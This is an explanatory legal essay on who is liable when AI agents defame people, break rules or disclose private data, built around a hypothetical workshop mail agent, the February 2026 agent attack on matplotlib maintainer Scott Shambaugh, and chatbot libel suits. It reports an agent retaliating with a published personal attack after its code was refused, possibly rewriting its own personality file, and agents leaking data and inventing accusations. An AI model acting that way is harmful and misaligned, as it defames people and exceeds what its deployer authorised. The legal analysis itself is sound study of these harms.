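# Legal liability when an AI agent defames someone, breaks a rule or exposes private data without being told to

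## AI agents, delegated authority and the three kinds of wrong

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps and can act, for example by sending messages, publishing text or opening files, without a person approving each step. People and companies give agents broad tasks. While carrying out a task, an agent sometimes does something, without being told to, that would be a legal wrong if a human had done it. It may send out a false accusation, break a rule that binds the business, or disclose someone's personal data. Anyone harmed then has to find a person or company that is legally liable. Most of the law they can use is older than the software and assumes that a human did the act with some state of mind.

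In a hypothetical case, the owner of a small furniture workshop goes on holiday and gives an AI agent a single instruction, to answer her mail while she is away. She connects it to her mailbox, customer list and accounts. On Monday a timber supplier asks about a short delivery. The agent searches old messages, finds one in which the owner wondered about a driver, and replies that the driver stole the wood. On Tuesday a customer asks which delivery days are free, and the agent attaches the whole schedule, with the names, addresses and phone numbers of forty other customers. On Wednesday it finds a half-finished draft about an autumn sale and sends it to everyone in the address book, including people who had opted out of advertising.

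The owner chose the agent's goal and what it could access, but neither she nor the company that built the software chose the accusation, the attachment or the mailing.

AI agents ordinarily take steps that nobody specifically told them to take, even when things go well. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of booking a holiday. The software breaks the goal into steps (pick a place, search for rooms, keep to the budget) and carries them out through a web browser, including getting the boarding passes. Kolt's *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a start-up founder who sets three AI agents to work and then leaves them alone. One scrapes websites for market research, one searches patent databases for product ideas, and one writes forecasts for investors. Depending on the facts, the agents may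 have broken the websites' terms of service, used other people's inventions without permission and misled the investors, with only the founder's opening instructions to go on.

More careful instructions only partly solve the problem. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes an "errant tool problem", in which software exceeds its user's wishes. One example is a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43. The paper argues that nobody can list every acceptable act and every limit in advance in a setting as complicated as the real world. Delegated authority is the power a person actually hands over through instructions, permissions and accounts together. In the workshop, the permissions were much wider than the instruction, and the delivery schedule could go out only because of those permissions.

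### Who could be sued

The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent software, which often come from different companies. The deployer, which some writers call the "operator", is the person or firm that puts the AI agent to work and sets its instructions and permissions. The workshop owner is a deployer. A user is someone other than the deployer who gives the agent a task or talks to it, such as a customer typing a question to a bank's assistant. The platform, such as a mail provider or a social network, carries or hosts the result.

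The Law Commission's longer list includes firms that prepare training data, firms that adapt a general model to a particular job, and firms that package and resell the product. These firms may be in several countries, and the Commission considers it currently unclear what duties each owes to an injured stranger.

Hosting platforms in the United States have statutory protection against liability for other people's words. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), in which a website operator lightly edited and posted an e-mail alleging that a woman owned paintings looted during the Second World War. The court held that federal law protected him from the defamation claim if he had reasonably understood the message as meant for publication, since selecting and editing another person's words did not make him their creator. The site's sponsor, which had paid $8,000,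 avoided liability for a different reason, because it had no right to control what the operator published. The statutory protection suits a mail provider much better than a developer whose own software composed the words.

Nobody can sue or prosecute an AI agent, according to the Law Commission, because it has no legal personality, the status that allows a human being or a company to hold rights, owe duties and appear in court. Every claim must therefore be against a person or a company. Where no person or company meets the conditions for liability, the Commission calls the result a "liability gap". It raises the possibility of granting AI systems some form of legal personality, but calls the idea potentially radical.

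### How far a human agent's authority reaches

Lawyers used the word "agent" long before programmers did. In agency law, a legal agent is a person who acts for another, called the principal. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the standard American account, the relationship arises when both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control (American Law Institute, *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, 2006). Restatements summarise judge-made law but do not bind courts, and Harris (2024) warns in *How the Apparent Agency Tort Doctrine Came Apart* that they sometimes misstate what the courts have established.

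Actual authority is the power that the principal has granted, as the agent reasonably understands it. An assistant told to order twenty hinges has actual authority to order them. Because instructions never cover everything, actual authority includes implied authority, the power to do what the task reasonably calls for. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a boss who, at three in the afternoon, hands an assistant a document that must reach a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although UPS would have cost $100 and the post office $75. This choice probably falls within implied authority, because the document was urgent and the boss didn't mention price. If the boss had set a spending limit of $100, it probably would not, and the assistant might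 have to bear the extra $50.

An agent has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes the agent is authorised and that belief traces back to something the principal did. DeMott illustrates this with two cases. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917) a record company sent a man to hire singers for recitals that compared live voices with recordings. It had authorised him to promise payment only out of the recitals' takings, but he promised unconditional fees, as was normal in the music trade. The singers had no reason to suspect the restriction, and the court ruled against the company. In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006) a man with an e-mail address at Recovery Express's domain bought scrap railcars for about $115,000, and his cheque bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express and lost. The court reasoned that if a company address were enough, the night watchman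 could sign the same contracts as the president. AI agents commonly write from an account in the firm's name, which similarly may show little more than a connection with the firm.

A different rule covers injuries to strangers. An employer is liable for torts (civil wrongs) that an employee commits within the scope of employment, which means while doing assigned work or something else under the employer's control. A delivery driver who knocks down a cyclist on the way to a customer is acting within that scope. A driver who has turned off the route to buy a sandwich probably is too. A driver who takes the van to the coast for the weekend is on a frolic, a departure so large that the employer is no longer vicariously liable. Under the Restatement, conduct falls outside the scope when it is part of an independent course that the employee did not intend to serve the employer at all. The rule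 mostly does not cover independent contractors. In an example from Lumen Learning, a householder is not liable when a plumber causes a traffic accident while hurrying to a leak.

### Why a computer program cannot be a legal agent

The Restatement does not apply the same rules to the workshop's mail agent as to a human assistant, though the two look very much alike. Comment e to section 1.04, which defines "person", treats computer programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, explains that a legal agent or principal must be a person able to hold rights and owe obligations, which a program is not. She classes programs with typewriters, calculators and fax machines. Kleinberger (2011) agrees that a program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. American legislation on electronic transactions does use the phrase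 "electronic agent", but the official commentary to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act describes such an agent as a machine and a tool of its user.

Desai and Riedl add the practical argument that agency law keeps human agents in line because they agree to serve and fear losing pay, owing damages or going to prison if they exceed their authority. Software doesn't consent and has nothing to lose, so Desai and Riedl would use agency law only by analogy, as a list of harms for engineers to prevent. Kolt (2026), by contrast, uses it chiefly to identify problems of discretion and loyalty.

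The tool view favours victims in one respect. DeMott rejects the comparison between a malfunctioning program and an employee on a frolic, even where neither the designer nor the user anticipated the malfunction. The workshop owner therefore cannot defend herself by saying that the software acted on its own.

Treating an AI agent as a tool also means that victims cannot hold anyone vicariously liable for what it does. Vicarious liability makes one person answer for another's wrong, and a tool commits no wrongs. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a non-binding legal statement published in July 2026, covers harms that nobody caused deliberately. According to *AI and liability* (2026), a summary by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce also concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI tool, because such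 liability requires another legal person who is liable in the first place. An employer may still answer for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

Section 7.08 of the Restatement shows most clearly what the driver loses. It makes a principal liable for a tort that a legal agent commits in dealing or communicating with outsiders, when the agent's apparent authority makes the tort possible or hides it. The typical case is a false statement, including a defamatory one. The materials on Open Casebook place this liability beside liability for acts that the principal actually authorised. The principal need not have known of the statement or wanted it. If the owner had left a human secretary in charge of her letters, and the secretary had called the driver a thief, the owner could be liable even though she was on a beach at the time. But section 7.08 applies to agents, and agents are persons, so a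 court would have to extend the rule to cover the mail software.

### What each wrong requires

A claim requires more than attribution, which means treating the AI agent's statement or act as that of a particular person or company. The other elements depend on the type of wrong. The table outlines the usual elements, using the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) for data protection.

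| Wrong | What the claimant or regulator must show | Guilty state of mind? |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | A statement about the claimant that harms their reputation, and its publication to at least one other person. US claimants generally have to prove it false; in England the defendant has to prove it true, and the claimant has to show serious harm. | US: negligence at least; actual malice if the claimant is a public official or public figure. England: none on the part of the statement's author. |
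| Breach of a regulatory duty | A rule that binds this person or firm, and conduct that falls short of it. Often no proof of harm. | Depends on the rule. Many require none; some offences require knowledge or recklessness. |
| Data protection breach | Personal data, a controller or processor with a duty, and a failure in that duty, such as disclosure without a legal ground or poor security. For compensation, also damage. | No knowledge necessary. A fine requires intention or negligence; against a claim for compensation, the controller must prove that it was in no way responsible. |

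Negligence is causing harm by failing to take the care a reasonable person would take. Actual malice means knowing that a statement is false, or recklessly disregarding whether it is, and does not require spite. A controller decides why and how personal data are used, and a processor handles them on the controller's behalf. The workshop owner is the controller of her customer list. Raji and Bashir (2026) note in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* that the GDPR and its American counterparts, such as California's consumer privacy act, still apply when an AI tool handles the data.

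A single e-mail to one supplier is enough to count as publication in defamation, but it is harder to decide who published it. The Taskforce's draft statement distinguished primary publishers, who create the material, from secondary publishers, who pass it on, which left a developer's position unclear. The final version instead defines a publisher as someone who "participated in, or authorised" the publication. Mishcon de Reya explain that a person is more likely to meet this test if they review the output before it goes out, or deliberately deploy the AI to make statements to the public in the course of business. The workshop owner did neither, but she did set the software to write to strangers in her name. A court could well find that sufficient, though the Taskforce expects the answer to depend heavily on the facts.

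### Direct, vicarious and strict liability

Because vicarious liability is mostly unavailable, claims against a deployer or developer will usually be direct, based on what that person or company did or failed to do. The owner gave the software a customer list that it hardly needed for answering letters, and had nobody check its replies. The developer may have shipped a mail agent with no approval step before mass mailings. Both are grounds for arguing negligence, even if nobody ordered the harmful act.

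Unpredictability is a weaker defence to negligence than it may seem, because the harm must be reasonably foreseeable but the exact mechanism need not be. The Law Commission gives the example of a household robot that passes an enormous number of safety trials and then injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons nobody can reconstruct. It is foreseeable that a robot sharing rooms with an infant might somehow hurt the child. The Commission is concerned about how far this reasoning extends, since on one view every odd act by an autonomous system is foreseeable because odd acts are to be expected. The makers' better defence is that they took every reasonable precaution and so breached no duty.

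Proving causation is another obstacle when the developer and deployer were both careless but neither lapse would have caused the harm alone. English courts can then relax the usual requirement that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's breach, and may accept instead that each breach materially contributed to the damage. The Taskforce sees no reason in principle to treat AI differently. The law is also unsettled on how far up the supply chain a claim can reach. The Law Commission gives the example of a healthcare provider that uses an AI system for diagnosis. The provider probably owes its patients a duty of care, but it is less clear what duty, if any, the developer of the underlying general model owes them.

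Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of fault. Its best-known form is product liability, which Britain and other European countries introduced in the 1980s so that people injured by a defective product could claim from a distant manufacturer. Product liability would suit the case of the robot but does little for the driver, because the British regime covers death, injury and damage to property, not lost reputation. The duties that English lawyers call non-delegable are close to strict liability. They include an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. Anyone who owes such a duty is likely to be liable if an AI system causes the harm the duty exists to prevent, even if they took care in deciding to use the system.

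### Wrongs that depend on knowledge

The difficulty is greatest where liability depends on what someone knew or intended. The Law Commission gives an example from financial services, where section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012 makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly make a false statement to induce someone to enter into certain agreements. In the example, a company lets an AI system handle all its correspondence with investors. The system learns that false claims about the company's products bring in more agreements, and starts making such claims. No employee reads the messages before they go out.

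The company can commit the offence only if it knew of the falsehood or was reckless. It knew messages were going out but did not know of any particular one. It was reckless only if it was aware of the risk and unreasonably took it, and the company may argue that it had tested the system thoroughly and thought such behaviour very unlikely. If a court accepts that, nobody has committed the offence, even though investors relied on false statements.

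American defamation law has the same weak point. Suppose the man in the owner's old e-mail was the town's mayor. He would have to prove actual malice, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about its truth. The owner never saw the sentence, so she could not have doubted it. The developer knows that its model, like every such model, sometimes produces falsehoods, but it did not know about this one. The problem would hardly arise with a human secretary, because the law can impute an employee's knowledge to the employer or hold the employer liable for a tort that the employee knowingly committed. The law does not recognise software as having a state of mind, so there is none to impute to the owner or the developer.

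How much this gap matters is debatable. The Law Commission points out that much of the harm people do to each other also goes without a remedy, and that a gap calls for reform only if it defeats the purposes for which the law imposes liability. The gap also doesn't cover everything the mail agent did. The forty customers don't have to prove that the owner knew about the schedule, and a regulator enforcing a strict-liability marketing rule doesn't have to prove that the owner knew about the mailing.

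The owner may become liable for the message after she comes home and learns of it. A principal can take on responsibility for an unauthorised act by approving it afterwards, which lawyers call ratification, but that doctrine too presupposes a legal agent. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* reports a case in which the court refused to find that five defendants had ratified an outside firm's unauthorised advertising text, because the firm did not have the necessary relationship with them. Software would seem to fail the same test. But a person can also adopt a statement without relying on agency law, and A&O Shearman's *AI liability* lists adoption among the ways in which a chatbot's misstatement may make someone liable. If the owner reads the message about the driver and repeats it to the next person who asks about the timber, she makes the accusation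 herself and is judged on what she knows by then.

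## The coding agent that published an attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent published a personal attack naming Scott Shambaugh, an engineer and one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, a widely used free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. The person who ran the agent later wrote that nobody had told it to do this. No court is known to have ruled on the post, and Shambaugh's published accounts mention no lawsuit. The incident is unusually well documented because the posts and their times are public and the person who ran the agent eventually came forward, though anonymously.

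### From the refused code to the apology

Matplotlib is open source, so anyone can read its code and propose changes. People submit changes as "pull requests" on GitHub, a website that hosts software projects, and a maintainer accepts or closes them. The programmer Willison (2026) describes how an account called crabby-rathbun, which used the name MJ Rathbun, opened one to address a minor performance problem that the project had labelled "Good first issue". The account ran on OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents. The agent later wrote, in a post that Longterm Wiki has copied, that the change cut the time for one operation from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds.

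Shambaugh closed the request, explaining that "this issue is intended for human contributors". According to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*, the volunteers had been dealing with a flood of AI-generated code, some pasted in by people and some submitted by agents on their own.

The agent then looked up Shambaugh's past contributions and published a post of about 1,100 words on its own website, under a title beginning "Gatekeeping in Open Source". It linked to the post under the closed request and added, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

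In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reconstructed the timing from GitHub's activity data. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack 8 hours in. A second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), listed next steps that included documenting "future incidents to build a case for AI contributor rights". The agent also published an apology within the 59 hours, but the original attack stayed online. The deployer left the agent running for six days after the attack, and it kept blogging and sending code to other projects during that time. Shambaugh asked the deployer to shut it down, and the GitHub account then went quiet.

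### The deployer's account

The deployer called the project a kind of social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts so that it couldn't access their personal data, and they switched between models from several companies. Its job was to "act as an autonomous scientific coder" that found bugs, fixed them and opened pull requests. They had the agent set its own timed reminders to look for projects, check for mentions of itself and respond to issues.

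The deployer also told the agent to build a website and blog frequently about its work, including its interactions with people on GitHub. The blog let the deployer see what the agent was doing without receiving messages from it.

In a message that Shambaugh reproduces, the deployer describes supervising the agent with replies of five to ten words, typically ones like "what code did you fix?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment on one of its requests, the deployer usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The deployer denies ordering the attack and admits not reviewing the post before it was published. Between those two statements, the deployer writes "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". A "not" is presumably missing, but a claimant's lawyer would certainly ask about it. After the agent passed on the angry reactions, the deployer told it, "you should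 act more professional".

OpenClaw agents load a text file called SOUL.md at the start of each session that describes the character they should adopt. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, champion free speech and, if it was right, not stand down. It also contained rules against being obnoxious and leaking private information, followed by a statement that everything else was "fair game". It also included an invitation for the agent to edit the file. The deployer does not know when the lines about free speech and not standing down were added, or whether the agent changed them. Shambaugh found no sign of jailbreaking, the elaborate prompting used to get around a model's safety training.

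### Who wrote the post

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted autonomously, with nobody instructing, reviewing or approving the post. The blog and the GitHub account already existed, and the agent could do everything it needed to through GitHub's command-line tool. The research and two posts of around a thousand words came too fast for a person working by hand, and contained obviously invented facts. The posts also read like AI text, whereas the deployer's message has spelling mistakes and a different kind of apostrophe. The apology and the absence of further attacks do not fit the behaviour of a troll. The first post stayed up after the apology, which suggests that nobody was watching closely.

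Within that 75%, Shambaugh considers two explanations for the personality file. The deployer may have written it more or less as it stands, which would explain a line like "Your a scientific programming God!". Or the agent may have gradually rewritten it, perhaps influenced by its time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Shambaugh thinks the truth is somewhere between the two.

Shambaugh puts the chance at 20% that the deployer ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it. The deployer is anonymous, nobody can verify their account, and the only activity logs are GitHub's. The deployer could have sent instructions at any time during the 59 hours. They waited six days before offering what Shambaugh considers a half-hearted apology. Somebody also launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story spreading, though he suspects opportunists with no connection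 to the deployer.

The last 5% covers the possibility that a human was posing as an AI. No attack of this type had happened before, and a Tsinghua University study estimated that people pretending to be bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook.

These are one victim's estimates, careful but based partly on a statement by the person with the most to gain from being believed. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6871* (2026) uses the word "Allegedly" in its heading for the story. A defamation claim would be an ordinary one in the 20% and 5% cases, because a human wrote or approved the words and a court could examine that person's state of mind. The lack of an instruction causes difficulty only in the 75% case.

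### Gatekeeping, prejudice and the line between fact and opinion

Whoever wrote the post, Shambaugh would have to show that it contained a false statement of fact. Calling a statement an opinion is not enough to protect it under American law. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the Supreme Court observed that saying "in my opinion" somebody is a liar still implies facts that could be proved false. But a harsh conclusion is generally protected if the writer accurately states the facts behind it, because readers can then judge for themselves.

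Much of the attack looks safe under that test. The commentary *When Bots Byte Back* summarises the accusations as discrimination, insecurity and ego-driven gatekeeping, with some speculation about Shambaugh's psychological motives. The agent's second post concluded that a maintainer who blocks a valid contribution because of AI is "protecting their ego". No evidence could prove or disprove that Shambaugh closed the pull request out of ego. The word "prejudice" would carry more legal risk if it meant prejudice against a group of people, since it might then imply unlawful conduct. Here the supposed victim was software, and anyone who followed the link could see the refusal and the reason for it.

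Other statements can be checked. One is the complaint of "No technical review" in the second post, but this may well be true, because Shambaugh had closed the request on policy grounds. The invented facts he mentions are a more promising basis for a claim, but each would have to be about him, false and damaging. A wrong count of his past contributions would not harm him. He would have a much better claim if the post had stated falsely that he rejected the code to submit the same improvement under his own name.

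For comparison, an Alabama jury in August 2026 awarded a former college basketball player $9.25 million after The New York Times wrongly placed him at a fatal shooting, as CBS News' *New York Times defamed ex-college basketball player Kai Spears* (2026) reports. Evidence can show whether someone was at a particular place on a particular night.

English law might treat the deployer more severely. Section 3 of the Defamation Act 2013 gives a defence of honest opinion if the statement is recognisably an opinion, indicates what it is based on, and is one that an honest person could have held on the facts. The claimant defeats the defence by showing that the defendant did not hold the opinion, and a deployer who never read the post can hardly have held the opinions in it. If the defendant published a statement made by another person, the claimant must instead show that the defendant knew or should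 have known that the author did not hold the opinion. No court has decided the point, but on a literal reading this rule does not cover a post written by software, because software is not a person. The deployer could then lose a defence that would have protected them if they had written the same words sincerely.

### A volunteer maintainer as a private figure

How much fault Shambaugh would have to prove depends on whether he is a private individual or a public figure. Since *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), American states have been able to let private individuals recover for defamation by proving negligence, and most do. Public figures have to prove actual malice, and they include people who are not generally famous but have voluntarily entered a particular public controversy to influence its outcome.

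When the post appeared, Shambaugh was a volunteer who had closed a pull request, so a court would probably treat him as a private figure for that post. The deployer could point out that he helps to run software that huge numbers of people depend on, and that he became a prominent voice on AI agents, though only after the post. According to Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, a magazine article about the episode, matplotlib became "a global phenomenon" when the agent attacked him. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), the Supreme Court held that defendants cannot create their own defence by making the claimant a public figure through the defamation.

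Shambaugh has since written several articles on the case and called for rules on identifying AI agents and tracing them to their owners. If an agent attacked his views on that subject now, a court could well treat him as a public figure for that debate.

Under *Gertz*, a private claimant who proves only negligence in a case about a matter of public concern can recover for actual injury, but not presumed or punitive damages. Shambaugh spent hours on the day of the attack drafting a rebuttal and reports that it has worked for now, which leaves less injury to compensate.

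### Broad permission and no review

If the deployer's account is true, no human was at fault at the moment of publication, so a court would have to look for fault earlier, in how the deployer set up and supervised the agent. American law could allow this, because the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* treats communicating a statement to others as publication whether it is done intentionally or through a negligent act.

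Several facts count against the deployer. They had told the agent to blog about its engagement on GitHub, which means its dealings with maintainers, so writing about identifiable people was part of its job. By telling it "You respond, dont ask me", they turned down the kind of consultation that might have caught the post. The personality file also encouraged the agent to hold its ground in a dispute.

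Precautions would also have been easy. The deployer wanted the blog in order to follow the agent's progress, and a private log would have worked just as well. They could also have had the agent save its posts as drafts, or forbidden it to write about named people. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, a law firm's advice on using AI in reporting, recommends vetting AI output like information from any other source. That advice is for people who publish professionally, and a court might expect less of a hobbyist, but the deployer did no vetting.

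In the deployer's favour, the task was to fix code, and nobody had seen an agent retaliate like this before. A commentator whom Shambaugh quotes calls the configuration "very tame". The deployer had also taken some care by isolating the machine, although this protected their own data rather than other people's reputations. Novelty is probably their best argument, but, as with the household robot, it is enough that harm of this general kind was foreseeable. An agent with a public blog, strong opinions and no editor might be expected to write something false about somebody eventually. Anyone who sets one up in the same way today would also find it harder to argue novelty, because this incident is well known.

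The negligence analysis is much the same whether the deployer wrote the combative lines or the agent added them. Either the deployer gave a quarrelsome character to a program that could publish, or they let the program rewrite the file that governed its public behaviour and did not keep track of the changes.

In a later GitHub comment, the agent disputed the view that "the operator is responsible". It wrote that it had received guidance to work things out with maintainers, and to stop wasting effort on arguments, only after the incident. Shambaugh considers the comment confused because the agent also wrote that it had deployed itself. If the guidance is genuine, though, it helps a claimant by showing how easily the deployer could have given the instruction beforehand.

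A jury could reasonably find the deployer negligent on these facts. The claim is weaker on whether the post contained a damaging falsehood at all. Suing the model's developer would be even harder, because the deployer switched between providers and has not identified whose model wrote the post.

### Leaving the post up

A deployer who did not read a post before the agent published it still has no excuse for leaving it online after reading it. This deployer must have known about the post by the time they contacted Shambaugh, and probably knew something much earlier, since they responded when the agent reported negative feedback. That response shows they knew people were complaining, but does not quite prove they had opened the post.

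Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a person is liable for continued publication if they intentionally and unreasonably fail to remove defamatory matter that they know is on display on property they control. The standard example is *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), in which someone had written a sexual slur about a woman on the toilet wall of a California tavern. Her husband telephoned and demanded that it be removed. The bartender said he was busy and would do it when he could, but the words were still there that evening. The appeal court held that a jury could find the tavern's owners responsible for republishing them. A deployer that controls a website is in a similar position to the tavern's owners, and can remove the words much more easily. It can no longer defend itself by saying that it never told the agent to publish the post, because the claim now concerns its own decision to leave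 the post up after learning of it.

It is less clear how readily courts would apply the rule to a web page. Under the single-publication rule, most American courts treat a post as published once, on the day it goes up, however long it stays up. Leaving the post up might therefore count mainly as evidence of fault and a reason for larger damages. The law is also unsettled on whether the federal protection for people who host others' words covers someone who hosts their own agent's output.

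Shambaugh complicated this part of the claim by asking GitHub not to delete the agent's account, so that a public record would survive. The deployer could argue that he accepted the post's continued presence from then on. Shambaugh could answer that preserving evidence is different from consenting to publication, and that the deployer could still have put a correction at the top of the page. The agent's apology is a poor substitute for that correction, since anyone who follows a link to the original attack may never see the apology.

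### Finding the deployer

To collect damages, a claimant must first identify the person behind the account. In the United States, a claimant usually sues "John Doe" and asks the court for permission to send subpoenas, which are orders to produce information, before the case has properly begun. GitHub could supply the account's e-mail address and the internet addresses used to log in. An internet provider could then match an address to a subscriber. The companies that supplied the models may have payment records, which would often be a quicker route. The deployer stressed that no single provider could see everything the agent was doing. This makes a provider less likely to notice trouble, but it does little to keep the deployer anonymous, since one bill with a name on it is enough to identify them. A deployer who ran an open model on their own computer and hid their internet address would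 be much harder to find.

The deployer's instructions to the agent are harder to obtain than the deployer's name. Federal law generally bars communications providers from handing over the contents of messages in response to a civil subpoena, but it is debatable whether this protects prompts sent to an AI model. The claimant may have to identify the deployer first and then demand the chat logs from them. Those logs would be the best evidence of whether the 75% explanation or the 20% one is right.

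The First Amendment protects anonymous speech, so courts do not order a speaker identified just because a claimant asks. In *Dendrite International v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeal court required the claimant to try to notify the anonymous speaker, identify the exact words complained of, and produce evidence supporting each element of the claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case against the speaker's interest in anonymity.

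Delaware's Supreme Court set a comparable test in *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), where a town councillor wanted the name of a blogger who had written of his "character flaws" and "mental deterioration". The councillor lost because the court thought reasonable readers would take the remarks as opinion. A judge could view "gatekeeping" similarly, and Shambaugh might then never learn whom to sue.

If the deployer opposed the subpoena, they would be claiming a speaker's right to anonymity for a text that, by their own account, they neither wrote nor read. They might do better to argue that the blog as a whole was their project, but claiming it as their own speech would make it harder to deny responsibility for its posts.

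Delay helps the deployer, because a claimant has only one year from publication to sue in the UK and two in Florida, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025). The attack appeared on 11 February 2026, so a one-year limit would expire in February 2027. Suing an unnamed defendant as "John Doe" does not always satisfy the deadline, because some courts refuse to let a claimant substitute the real name after it passes. Shambaugh has found clues to the deployer's location but has declined to publish them, to avoid a witch hunt.

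### When a known person publishes what AI wrote

A few days after the attack, the technology site Ars Technica covered the story and printed quotations from Shambaugh that AI had made up. Shambaugh guesses that a chatbot could not open his blog, which blocks AI scrapers, and produced plausible sentences instead, which nobody checked. The quotations were false statements of fact about what he had said, whereas much of the agent's attack was opinion. They did him little harm because they were roughly what he might have said. Ars Technica admitted the error, and its reporter apologised and took responsibility. If the quotations had damaged him, Shambaugh would have known whom to sue, and the dispute would have been about how careful the reporter had been.

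The same question of human fault arises in a defamation case involving a University of Tennessee coach, which Satterfield (2026) describes in *When AI defames, is a human to blame?* as a test of AI-generated content. A person who publishes text that a chatbot composed is normally responsible for it as a publisher, just as someone who repeats a rumour is responsible for doing so. Because the person chose to publish, a court can attribute the publication to them without having to find an instruction to the AI, and can ask what they knew about the tool and what they did to check the result.

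*Ronald Austin v. Angela Kay Plese*, an ordinary case in the Tennessee Court of Appeals, shows how small the error can be. A woman wrote on Facebook that her neighbour had a Texas conviction for deadly conduct with a gun. The neighbour had pleaded guilty many years earlier to an offence called "deadly conduct", as part of a deal in a drink-driving case, but no gun was involved. The trial court found for the neighbour and her husband. Day on Torts' *Defamation based on Facebook post affirmed* reports that the appeal court upheld a $75,000 verdict in March 2025.

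A chatbot summarising a court record could easily make the same mistake by reporting a real plea with a false detail. If Plese had copied the sentence from a chatbot, the dispute would have been over whether a reasonable person would have relied on it without looking up the record.

The *Plese* case has also raised the question of whether a claimant who has suffered no reputational harm can recover for defamation, which her lawyers asked the US Supreme Court to decide in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Horwitz, Martin and Bursch, 2026). A rule against such claims would matter to anyone who, like Shambaugh, answers an attack quickly enough to limit the damage.

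The coach could have to prove a higher degree of fault than Shambaugh, who would probably need to prove only negligence but would first have to find the deployer. In *Curtis Publishing v. Butts* (1967), the Supreme Court treated the University of Georgia's athletic director, a former football coach, as a public figure. If a court treated the Tennessee coach the same way, proof that someone had carelessly trusted an AI tool would not be enough, because a person who trusts the tool may honestly believe what it produced.

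## Walters v. OpenAI and Starbuck v. Google: fault when no person wrote the statement

Two American rulings deal directly with false accusations that a company's software wrote and nobody at the company read. A Georgia judge ended the claim in *Walters v. OpenAI* in May 2025, and a Delaware judge let a similar claim go ahead in *Starbuck v. Google* in July 2026. Both cases concern chatbots that answered questions, not AI agents. OpenAI and Google each ran the products they had built, so neither judge had to divide responsibility between developer and deployer. The reasoning on fault is the part of these rulings that applies best to agents, because nobody had told the chatbots to accuse anyone.

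There is little other case law. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh counted nine American suits of this kind. Some produced no ruling on the merits. According to Haynes Boone, a claim against Microsoft went to arbitration, and Starbuck settled an earlier claim against Meta within four months.

### The reader who did not believe ChatGPT

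Mark Walters hosts two syndicated radio programmes about gun rights. In May 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against Washington State's attorney general. The ABA Journal reports that ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link Riehl gave it, and produced false information only after further questions. ChatGPT described a case called *Gottlieb v. Walters*, in which the foundation's founder was suing Walters, supposedly its former treasurer, for embezzling money and falsifying records. No such case exists, and Walters had never been the treasurer. His lawyers point out in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) that ChatGPT also supplied the full text of the imaginary complaint.

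Riehl confirmed within about 90 minutes that the story was false and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI. After the two sides exchanged evidence, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. She gave three grounds, each of which was enough on its own to support the ruling.

The first was that the output had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken it as stating actual facts. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and OpenAI had repeatedly warned him that it might. The lawsuit he asked about was more recent than the model's training data. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* adds that he had the real complaint and could check it. Cason also held that a statement is not defamatory if the person who reads it does not believe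 it.

It is unclear how much this result depended on the disclaimers. The law professor Goldman observes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that if such warnings are enough to defeat liability, no lawsuit of this kind can succeed. But Riehl had several other reasons for doubt, and most people who ask a chatbot about a stranger have fewer. Walters's lawyers compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who admits that a story may be untrue and tells it anyway, which American law does not usually excuse. A court in Munich has considered the same kind of warning under German law.

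### What Walters failed to prove

The second ground was lack of fault, so Walters would have lost even if Riehl had believed every word. To prove negligence, he had to show what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done and that OpenAI had done less. He offered no evidence on either point. He argued instead that releasing ChatGPT was negligent in itself, because OpenAI knew that ChatGPT would sometimes invent facts. Cason answered that this "would impose a standard of strict liability, not negligence". Under that standard, a developer would be liable for every mistake its language model made, however careful the developer was.

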